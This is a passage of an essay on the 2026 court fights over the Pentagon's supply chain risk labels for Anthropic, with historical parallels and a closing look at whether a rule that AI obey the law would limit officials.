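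The courts have so far disagreed about how much power the American government has over AI companies. Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the labels as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the president's order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from dealing with the company.

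*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains the distinction behind her ruling. The Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy from someone else, but it may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them. The judges who took away the City of London's charter in 1683 did not make this distinction.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic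 has an interest in saying so, but one judge also dissented from the ruling.

The full court had not yet answered on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could still afford to refuse, and Görgen reports that in September it hoped to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A smaller company might have given in before any judge heard the case.

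When Parliament abolished the East India Company's rule in 1858, it set some limits on ministers. A legislature that let its government take over an AI-run entity could do the same. For example, it could give an independent body the power to inspect how officials trained the AI, and require officials to get a court's approval before using the AI against citizens.

Cotra's rule that AI should obey the law could constrain officials as well as companies, since a model that followed it would refuse a minister's illegal order. But it would not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the Pentagon wanted to be allowed all lawful uses, and a model trained only to obey the law would have had no reason to refuse. If the law allows a kind of surveillance or an autonomous weapon that the public would not accept, the legislature has to ban it.
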